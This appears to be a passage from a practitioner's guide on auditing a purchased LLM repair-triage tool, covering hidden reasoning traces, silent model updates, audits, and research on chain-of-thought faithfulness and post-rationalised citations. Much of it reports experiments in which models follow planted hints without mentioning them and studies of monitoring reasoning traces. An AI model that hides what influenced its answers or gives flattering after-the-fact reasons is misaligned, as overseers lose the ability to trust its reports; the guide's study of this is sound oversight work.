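In the leaking ceiling case, the most valuable record is the full text that the vendor sent to the model. The vendor can save that text without the model provider's permission. If the vendor doesn't provide it when asked, it either didn't keep the text or doesn't want to share it.

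### Token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the candidate tokens, as logarithms. In an example from OpenAI, a model greets a user with "Hello", which has a log probability of −0.317. "Hi" has −1.319. Since *p* = exp(*ℓ*), the model gave "Hello" a probability of 73% and "Hi" 27%. For an answer of several tokens, the logarithms add up:

*P*(answer) = exp(*ℓ*<sub>1</sub> + *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> + … + *ℓ<sub>n</sub>*)

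If the association could see that "70" had been nearly as likely as "35", it could send such cases to a person. It still wouldn't know why the model gave the two numbers similar probabilities.

OpenAI no longer offers token probabilities for its strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with reasoning turned off, which smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna allow but GPT-6 Astra doesn't. The same restriction applies to the temperature setting, so a vendor that uses Astra can't adjust it to make scores less random. Customers don't always learn of such limits in advance. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers were using error messages to work out which models still returned probabilities.

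The figures would also be less informative for a reasoning model. The model usually writes several paragraphs of reasoning before it writes "35", so the probability of "35" at that point may be 99% even if another run would reason differently and end at 70. An operator can learn more by repeating the whole request. If 60 of 100 repeats give 35, the model's true rate of answering 35 is probably between 50% and 70%.

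### What providers show of a model's reasoning

The largest US providers let customers see at most a summary of the reasoning trace. OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning of the models it hosts, and it returns a summary only if the developer requests one. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes Anthropic's summaries, and recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty field by default. A vendor that kept the default settings could therefore truthfully tell the association that it had no reasoning summaries.

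Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with summaries on request. According to *Gemini の思考*, a newer Japanese version of the guide, the summary can be empty even when the model has reasoned. All three companies also send an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the developer returns with the next message so the model can continue from it. The customer may have this copy on its own computers but can't read it.

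Customers can also see how many tokens the model used for reasoning, since they pay for those tokens. A vendor could use the count to find out whether the model reasoned about the leak at all, or whether it reasoned much more about that message than about similar ones.

Other providers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they return. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven providers as of March 2026. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral returned raw reasoning through their APIs, OpenAI and Google returned summaries, and xAI returned neither. The paper also lists Anthropic's API as returning raw reasoning, with the older Claude Opus 4 as its example, but Anthropic's current documentation rules this out. What an operator can see also depends on how a company distributes a model. Anyone running OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can read their raw reasoning,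 but OpenAI's hosted models do not offer this, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

Raw traces are hard to read. Chen and colleagues gave an example trace containing errors to nine people who often used reasoning models. Many found it too long and repetitive, and several couldn't connect its premises to its conclusions. A separate problem is whether the reasoning text, raw or summarised, reflects what caused the output.

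Even summaries can stop arriving without notice. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers reported that the detailed summaries they had requested from OpenAI's o3 model were often missing. OpenAI eventually traced the problem to a change it had since rolled back, but some developers replied that they still had the problem. An operator that relies on summaries as evidence should check regularly that its vendor is still receiving them.

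### What normally stays hidden

Operators should expect to go without the following, whichever way they buy a closed model.

- The weights are the provider's most valuable property, and anyone who copied them could run the model without paying.
- Activations exist while the model handles a request, and a provider has little reason to store them. For the leak message, there may be nothing left to disclose. The provider could recompute them if it still had the exact text and the exact version of the model.
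- Training data is vast, and it often includes copyrighted or personal material that the provider can't freely pass on.
- The vendor's instructions may be only a page or two long. Vendors keep them back to protect their work from competitors and to make the tool harder to manipulate.
- Routing can save a vendor money. If it sends short messages to a cheap model and long ones to a better one, two tenants with the same leak could get answers from different models.
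- Filters are easier to get around once a company publishes the exact rules.

Of these, the association is most likely to get the vendor's instructions, which would probably also help it most, because a single rule in them could explain why so many leaks score low. The vendor can also easily provide information about routing by saving the name of the model with each score.

### Silent updates and substituted models

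A version label helps only if the model it names stays the same. Anthropic states that, from its 4.6 generation onward, it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and that each new version gets a new name. Some of its older names were aliases, which pointed to the newest version. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended fixed versions for live products because aliases switched to a new version, typically within a week of its release. A vendor that used an alias would have received a new model without changing its own code.

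OpenAI also offers snapshots, which are meant to keep a version fixed. One of the names for its GPT-5.5 model includes the date 23 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one entry, "gpt-6-astra", under "all available snapshots and aliases" for that model. A customer can't tell from the name alone whether it is a snapshot or an alias. OpenAI's replies have also included a "fingerprint" that let developers notice changes in the system running the model, but OpenAI has marked it as deprecated (on the way out).

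Fixed versions also expire. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the 7 August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. If a tenant complains about a score from this model after the shutdown, neither the association nor the vendor can rerun the message on it.

The model's behaviour may also change while the model itself stays the same. The vendor can edit the model's instructions or filters overnight. Some changes are unintended. Anthropic warns that if a vendor's software switches Claude's reasoning on or off halfway through a turn, the API returns no error and answers without reasoning.

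Substitution goes further than an update, because the company serves a different model from the one it names, usually to save money. For example, a company that hosts an open-weight model can store the weights at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers.

A customer can detect such changes without any inside access, by comparing samples of outputs. For the repair tool, it would work like this:

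1. The association writes 50 test messages, sends each one ten times and saves the results. It uses a test account so that no contractor turns up.
2. Some weeks later it sends the same messages again, with the same settings and documents.
3. It measures whether the outputs within each batch are more alike than outputs from different batches. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

   MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

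   where *x* and *x*′ are outputs from the old batch, *y* and *y*′ are outputs from the new one, and *k* is a score for how similar two texts are. If nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero.
4. For each message, it mixes the old and new outputs, splits them at random and calculates the measure again, a thousand times over. If only ten of the random splits give a difference as large as the real one, chance would produce such a difference about 1% of the time.

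Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. They then tested 31 services from companies that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave outputs detectably different from those of the weights Meta had released.

Their comparison needed a genuine copy of the model, which anyone can download for Llama. Nobody outside the provider has one for a closed model, so the association can compare the tool only with its earlier behaviour. This test would never reveal that the vendor had, from the first day, used a cheaper model than it advertised.

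Repeated tests also produce false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, twelve monthly tests of an unchanged tool have a 46% chance of at least one alarm (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>). After an alarm, the association should repeat the test before confronting the vendor.

A confirmed difference shows that something changed but not what changed, because new weights, an edited instruction, a different filter or a new search method could all shift the scores in the same way. The difference may also be unimportant. If the new version writes "minor leak" where the old one wrote "slow leak", the test may detect a change even though every score is the same.

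A real change in a model's behaviour is easy to misread. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many readers concluded that the model had got worse at mathematics. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so the test had measured a change in how the model guessed. Including composite numbers would have shown this. The association's test should likewise include messages of every level of urgency, because otherwise a general shift towards low scores could look like a sudden inability to recognise emergencies.

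### What the documents cover

Providers and vendors also supply documents. A model card briefly describes a model, its intended uses and its test results. A system card is usually longer and also covers safeguards and safety tests. Anthropic has published a model card for Claude 3 and system cards for later models such as Claude 4. The association can learn from these documents that a model has known weaknesses, for instance in certain languages. But the provider writes them before or at release, chooses most of the tests, and knows nothing about the repair tool.

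A vendor's instructions for use are closer to what the association needs, because they describe the product it bought. The EU AI Act requires them for tools it classes as high-risk, and they should cover the intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and the logs. The association should ask what data any accuracy figure came from, because a figure based on hospital maintenance requests would be of little use to a landlord.

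The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) contains a Model Documentation Form for model providers, which marks who may receive each item. Companies that build the model into their own products can get information such as its intended uses, how to integrate it and the types of data used in training. Fuller accounts of the training process and energy use are reserved for the authorities. In the repair example, the vendor would receive the first set of information and the association would receive nothing directly. The association can still ask the vendor whether it has requested the form and what it learned.

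The US federal government asks for similar documents as a customer. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which requires agencies to obtain documents from sellers of large language models, including an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, and guidance for users. Agencies must also have a way to report bad outputs. The memorandum carries out an executive order on political neutrality in AI, so its purpose is not to explain individual outputs. But the order lists the system prompt among the things a vendor can disclose to show compliance, and it advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible. Private buyers can cite the order if a vendor says that nobody discloses system prompts.

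How much providers publish varies widely. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 indicators. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release.

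The index measures what a company tells the public about its models. An operator may learn more about its own case from a vendor that keeps good logs, even if the model comes from a low-scoring provider, than from a vendor that uses an IBM model but keeps no logs.

### What outside assessors add

A provider's documents are self-reported, but outside assessors can check parts of them against material that customers never see. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that different groups typically have: white-box for internal teams, grey-box for trusted outside auditors, and black-box for independent researchers and users.

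Two recent arrangements give assessors more than that. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

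For an operator, these reports are better evidence than a system card, because the company doesn't decide what they conclude. But a reader can't judge what a redaction removed, and a vendor may have moved to a newer model by the time a delayed report appears. A report may also leave out a problem because it fell outside the agreed scope and nobody looked for it. For example, an assessor who studied how OpenAI monitors its internal agents has not checked how well its models read repair requests.

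*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-level scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Level 2 requires more access to non-public information and looks at risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. As of January 2026, the paper describes level 1 as the best of current practice and levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. If a vendor advertises that outsiders have audited its model, the association can ask how much of the evidence the auditors collected themselves.

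Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, since models, the software around them and users' behaviour keep changing. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Without such conditions, a customer can't tell whether a report from March still applies in November.

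### From the model to one operator's tool

Even a careful and recent audit of a model may not apply to a tool built on it. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to test one component in isolation and draw conclusions about the whole system. Vadlamani and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, since failures can also start in the data or in how the parts fit together.

Even if the vendor's software worked perfectly, the association's error rate could differ from the published one because its tenants differ from the people whose messages were in the test. Suppose a model misjudges the urgency of 2% of messages in fluent English and 20% of messages in broken English. If 5% of the test messages are in broken English, the vendor correctly publishes an error rate of 2.9% (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%). If 40% of the messages from the association's tenants are in broken English,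 the same model has an error rate of 9.2% there (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20%).

The vendor's software can then raise or lower that rate. A form that cuts messages off after 200 characters will cause errors that nobody could find by testing the model. A filter that marks every message mentioning water near electrics as urgent could prevent the mistake about the leaking ceiling.

Problems reported in a model may not apply to a tool built on it either. If a system card reports that a model sometimes takes actions nobody asked for when it controls a computer, the association should find out what the model in its repair tool can control. A model that can only return a score and a sentence cannot take such actions. If the vendor later lets it book contractors, the finding becomes relevant, and the association may learn of the change only from the release notes.

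## Can the tool's own explanation be trusted?

The repair tool gives a reason with every score, so the housing association doesn't have to ask the vendor for one. Some tools also show the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes before it answers) or a summary of it, and some cite documents as sources for an answer. A language model produces all of these the same way it produces any other text, by writing a plausible continuation, and that process doesn't guarantee that they identify what caused the output. Operators often treat them as records of how the tool reached its output anyway.

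### How a model comes to write a reason

Each token that a language model writes depends on the text before it, so it matters whether the vendor's instructions ask for the score or the reason first. If the score comes first, the model has already written "35" when it starts on "slow leak, no immediate hazard", so that reason can't have contributed to the score. It may sound sensible only because a sensible-sounding justification is likely to follow a repair request and a low number. If the reason comes first, the model computes the score from text that includes the reason, so the reason may have influenced the score. The association can ask the vendor which order the tool uses.

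Asking the tool afterwards gives even weaker evidence. If a staff member pastes in the message and the score the next day and asks why, the model writes a justification from them. It would probably do the same for a score the staff member had made up.

A reasoning trace is more likely to be a cause of the answer, because the model computes its answer from a text that includes the trace. But that text also includes the tenant's message, which the model can use directly, whatever the trace contains. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' answers depended on the trace by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, and checking whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their finding that this dependence varied substantially between tasks. A summary of the trace is less direct evidence, because a different model usually writes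 it and may leave out or add something.

Even researchers often take reasoning text for an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) reviewed 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning in words). It estimates that 244 of them also treated this reasoning as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

### Planting a hint

It is hard to check whether an explanation names the cause of an output when nobody knows the cause, so researchers supply a cause themselves.

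1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question with an added hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the option in the hint. In these cases the hint very probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the model's text mentions the hint as a reason for the answer.

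The result is a faithfulness rate:

faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose text acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that changed to the hinted option)

For the repair tool, the hint could be the line "the caretaker had a look and says it can wait", added to the tenant's message. If the score drops from 70 to 35 and the tool still gives the reason as "slow leak, no immediate hazard", that reason omits the line that lowered the score.

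Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers but went unmentioned in the written reasoning. A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, says this refutes a naive picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. The experiment doesn't support the broader conclusion that the reasoning is worthless.

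In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed trace is not necessarily more complete. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more, but they appeared in its traces in under 2% of cases.

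Young's *Lie to Me* extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions, six types of hint and 41,832 runs. Text hints changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. That rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

The type of hint mattered about as much as the model. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was an answer key that somebody had supposedly obtained without authorisation, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and only 35.5%, the lowest rate, when it was the option the model had supposedly chosen in an earlier conversation. The repair tool may receive a similar hint, because its search can retrieve earlier jobs at the same address. The experiment suggests that if an old score lowers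 the new one, the model's text will often leave this out, although nobody has tested this on repair requests.

### How the rate depends on the checker

*Lie to Me* reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints at a rate of 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported in 2025. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a more generous definition of acknowledgement could each explain part of the difference.

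A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), shows how much the definition of faithfulness can affect the measured rate. Three automatic checkers classified the same 10,276 cases. A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the patterns missed raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, gave a rate of 69.7%.

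The checkers' results differed most on the cases involving the professor. The patterns and panel counted 97.3% of these cases as faithful, while the Claude judge counted 53.9%. Suppose a trace reads "the professor thinks it's B, but I'll work it out myself", and then ends at B for an unconvincing reason. The patterns detect the mention of the professor and count the trace as faithful. A judge looking for dependence on the professor's view may not, since the trace presents that view as irrelevant.

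| Model | Faithful according to the Claude judge | Faithful according to patterns and panel | Hint words in the thinking but not in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 81.0% | 71.9% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

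Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with one checker and seventh with the other. Young compared the checkers with each other, not with labels from human readers, so the figures don't show which checker is more accurate. If a vendor advertises that its model's reasoning is "95% faithful", the association should ask what counted as faithful and who or what decided.

### What reaches the final answer

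The last column of the table comes from *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), which searched the thinking text and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Among 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer, 55.4% had such words only in the thinking, 32.4% in both texts, 0.5% only in the answer and 11.8% in neither. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention a hint in any of its 819 answers.

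Most operators see only the final answer, because the largest US providers show at most a summary of the reasoning. The models in the table with the most faithful reasoning traces also give some of the least informative answers, so a good result for a model's reasoning may not apply to the one-sentence reason in the association's queue.

The word search is crude because its terms included "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which also appear in ordinary reasoning. They are more likely to appear in a trace of several thousand tokens than in a short answer. The prompt had also asked for a choice of one option, not for a list of influences. The true gap may therefore be smaller than 55.4%, but it is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, because some models almost never mentioned the hint in their answers.

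In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) reports results from 11 models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes in 99.4% of cases. Mehta concludes that models see influential information and choose not to report it.

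The experiment doesn't establish that, because the 20.7% covers all trials with a hint, including many in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so there was no influence to report. The follow-up question also suggested its own answer, which can produce false reports. In Mehta's data, models instructed to look for hints reported one in 68.2% of trials where the question contained none. Mehta also acknowledges that nobody checked the automatic word matching against human judgement.

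The findings on instructions are more useful to an operator. Telling models that somebody was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to report any hints led them to mention far more, but their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of trials in which they followed misleading hints rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. If the association added "list everything that influenced this score" to its settings page, it would probably get longer lists that included some invented influences, and it might get worse scores.

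### What a model can report about itself

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing, which follows a computation through a model's internal features, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path estimated the size of the sum while a parallel path worked out only the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together the paths gave 95, the only number ending in 5 that was close to the estimate.

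When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. But they found no sign that it had used this method. A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add separately, by whatever internal method predicted the right digits.

The researchers also compared written reasoning with internal computation on harder problems. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the trace of its internals matched the steps it wrote. It could not directly compute the cosine of 23,423. In one case, its written answer described using a calculator, which it did not have, and it appeared to guess. In another, the user mentioned having got 4 for the whole problem. The step after the cosine was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the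 cosine as 0.8. The written steps look like ordinary working in all three cases. The researchers chose these examples, so the examples show that such mismatches happen but not how often.

Some models might still have a kind of access to their internal states that outside observers lack. Researchers call this introspection, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for it as mixed. Researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggested that it drew on information that its behaviour alone did not reveal. Lindsey (2025) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into models' activations, and the models could sometimes detect and name the concept. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched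 those of other models.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that some of the positive results have simpler explanations. In one type of experiment, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input text did equally well, so the models may not have needed any knowledge of their activations. In another, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but they couldn't reliably tell tampering from odd changes to the input, so they may only have detected that something was unusual.

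A later paper, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), uses a task designed with such objections in mind. It requires that a report be accurate, that it change when the internal state changes, that the state influence the report inside the model and not through text the model has already written, and that the report come from a representation of the state itself. The experiments kept the visible text the same and changed only the activations, and the reports changed with them. This is evidence that internal states causally affect reports, at least for states that researchers had artificially altered.

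A model's reports about its longer-term habits are less reliable. Models trained to behave in a particular way can sometimes describe that behaviour, but *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable without further training. The paper describes a way to train models specifically to report what they have learned.

None of these experiments involved asking a model why it gave a particular request a particular score. A model might detect an artificially inserted concept without having access to the computation that turned a sentence about a ceiling into a score of 35. People have similar limits. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which people confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably had not caused those choices. A surveyor's account of a decision may also be partly a rationalisation, but the surveyor can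 inspect the ceiling again.

### When written reasoning is informative

In most of these experiments, the model can use the hint without reasoning in writing. It can simply copy the answer from "the professor believes it's B", so it isn't surprising that the text often omits the professor. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested what happens when the model needs to reason in writing.

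METR gave two Claude models and one Qwen model mathematics questions that were too hard for them, together with one of 131 clues to the answer. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others contained a calculation or puzzle. The answers were whole numbers instead of options A to D, so the models were very unlikely to guess them. METR used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one required the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepted a trace that showed every major step in working out the clue, even if it attributed the number to a dream.

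Even with complex clues, the models were often unfaithful under the strict definition, but almost never under the relaxed one. Among 21,272 traces with clues that the models could not solve without written reasoning, METR found only three that were plausibly unfaithful. METR also built a detector, a language model that was given the question, the trace and the answer but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine solutions.

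*cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* describes an experiment by Emmons and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of reasoning. Rationalisation justifies an answer the model could have given anyway, while computation is reasoning the model needs to reach its answer. Models tended to follow simple hints without mentioning them, but they chose the answers suggested by complex hints hardly more often than they did with no hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. A trace that leaves out a hint may still correctly describe some of the considerations behind the answer.

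In METR's tests, the models ignored many clues unless a special and rather unnatural prompt pushed them to use the clues, and that prompt may also have made them mention the clues more. METR tried to counter this by having expert prompters look for ways to make the models hide their reasoning, and the results held up against modest efforts of that kind. The difficulty of the problems also helped the detector, since a trace that reaches the right answer to a very hard problem without solving it is suspicious in itself. An operator would lack that advantage with a trace that reaches 35 for a leaking ceiling, because there are many ordinary ways to arrive at 35.

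The repair tool's task is probably closer to the easy hints than to METR's puzzles. A capable model can judge a two-line message without writing anything down, so any reasoning it writes may be mostly justification. The same model might depend heavily on its written reasoning to plan a week of visits for 12 contractors.

Reading the text alone is a poor way to tell which traces are faithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on five datasets of faithful and unfaithful traces. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, so guessing scores 0.5. For traces from a Qwen model, a language model that read only the text scored between 0.44 and 0.67. A detector that tracked the model's activations as it wrote averaged 0.749. That detector still made many errors, and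 it requires access to activations, which users of closed models don't have.

A correct answer doesn't show that the stated reasoning is faithful either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how far each step of a reasoning trace, and the final answer, depended on the earlier steps that appeared to support it. Unfaithfulness by this measure was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

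### What the association can use the reasons for

Reasons and traces are still useful for finding errors. If the tool gives the reason "tenant reports damp patch, no electrics nearby" for a message that mentions a light, staff can see the mistake without knowing whether that reason caused the score. Repeated mistakes of the same kind may point to a fault elsewhere, such as a form that cuts messages short.

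They can also suggest hypotheses. If a trace mentions a closed job at the same address, the association can ask the vendor to run the message again without that job. The trace helps the association choose which of many possible causes to test, but the evidence about the cause comes from the test.

What a trace leaves out is much weaker evidence than what it contains. Suppose remarks by caretakers influence a proportion *p* of the scores for messages that contain one, and the trace mentions the remark in a proportion *a* of the cases it influenced and in no others. If a trace doesn't mention the remark, the probability that it influenced the score anyway is

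*p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and *a* at 54%, the rate for the professor's opinion in *Lie to Me*, the probability falls to about 5% when the trace doesn't mention the factor. With *a* at 25%, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is still about 8%. The association therefore should not tell a tenant that their poor English made no difference merely because the tool's reason doesn't mention it. More generally, it should not use a model's explanation to certify the cause of a decision to a tenant, an auditor or a court.

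### Why a correct citation may not be the source

A correct citation does not show that the model used the source, though citations seem easier to trust because a reader can look them up. Suppose the repair tool adds "see repairs policy, section 4" to its reason, and section 4 does give ten working days for slow leaks. The model may still have reached the score without using that section.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), by Wallat and colleagues, distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model is given documents from a search before it answers. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the answer causally depended on that document. A model may produce an answer it learned in training and then cite a document that agrees with it, which Wallat and colleagues call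 post-rationalisation.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for it with a kind of swap.

1. A model answered a question from five passages and ended each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences and added them to a passage that it had not cited for that sentence.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the citation moved to the altered passage. The original source was still there.

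In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead.

On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of citations moved in this way. On a fourth set, based on web pages, 2.9% did. With the planted words removed, the model never cited the other passage for that sentence, so the words caused the change. Three further models, which other teams had trained by rewarding correct answers, did no better overall. A vendor that trains its model to answer more accurately may therefore not make its citations more faithful.

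The experiment used small models with seven billion parameters, so larger ones may differ. The planted words also arguably gave the cartoon passage a little real support. A citation that stays where it was can still be unfaithful, since the model may have had the answer without using the documents and kept choosing the same matching one. This test can't detect that.

A correct citation is still useful because staff can check the statement against it, whether or not the model relied on the document. If section 4 does allow ten working days for slow leaks, the association can defend that rule on its own merits. But it has to find out whether this leak was slow, and it can't tell the tenant that section 4 was the reason for the 35.

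### How explanations affect the people who read them

An explanation may help staff decide whether to accept a score, or it may only reassure them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with 125 people in five groups of 25. The participants had finished high school, and the questions came from a difficult Indian entrance exam for engineering, so most participants could follow an explanation but not check the answer themselves. Each participant saw eight answers from an AI model, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong.

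| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right, but their figures only partly support this. Compared with no explanation, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. Each group judged roughly 100 wrong answers, so this is a difference of about four judgements and could easily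 be chance. The seven-point improvement from arguments on both sides could also be chance. False trust, the paper's term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%.

More worryingly, participants' feeling of understanding was a poor guide both to where an explanation came from and to whether the answer was right. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards and had no part in producing the answers. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly.

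Repairs staff know far more about leaks than these participants knew about physics, which could help them, but they also see far more correct scores than wrong ones, which may make them less watchful. Arguments on both sides at least did no harm in the experiment, so the association could ask the vendor to replace the single reason with the best argument for a higher score and the best one for a lower score. For the leaking ceiling, the obvious argument for a higher score is that there is water next to a light. A member of staff who read that could have sent an electrician without knowing how the model arrived at 35.

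## Do feature attributions explain a vendor's score?

Many bought tools calculate a score from a fixed list of variables, such as income, length of employment and number of missed payments. They don't read free text or write reasons. Banks use them to assess credit and detect fraud, and employers use them to rank job applicants. The vendor's dashboard often shows "top factors" beside the score. These usually come from a separate calculation called feature attribution, which divides one output of a model among its input variables.

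Suppose the housing association also buys a tool that estimates the risk that a new tenant will fall behind with the rent. One applicant gets 0.70, and the dashboard lists "previous arrears" first and "income" second. Whether the association can repeat those reasons to the applicant depends on how the vendor calculated them.

### LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple formula that holds only for cases close to the one being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method for any model that sorts cases into classes, and it also works for models that produce scores.

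1. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's record by changing its values at random.
2. It sends each copy to the model and saves the score.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
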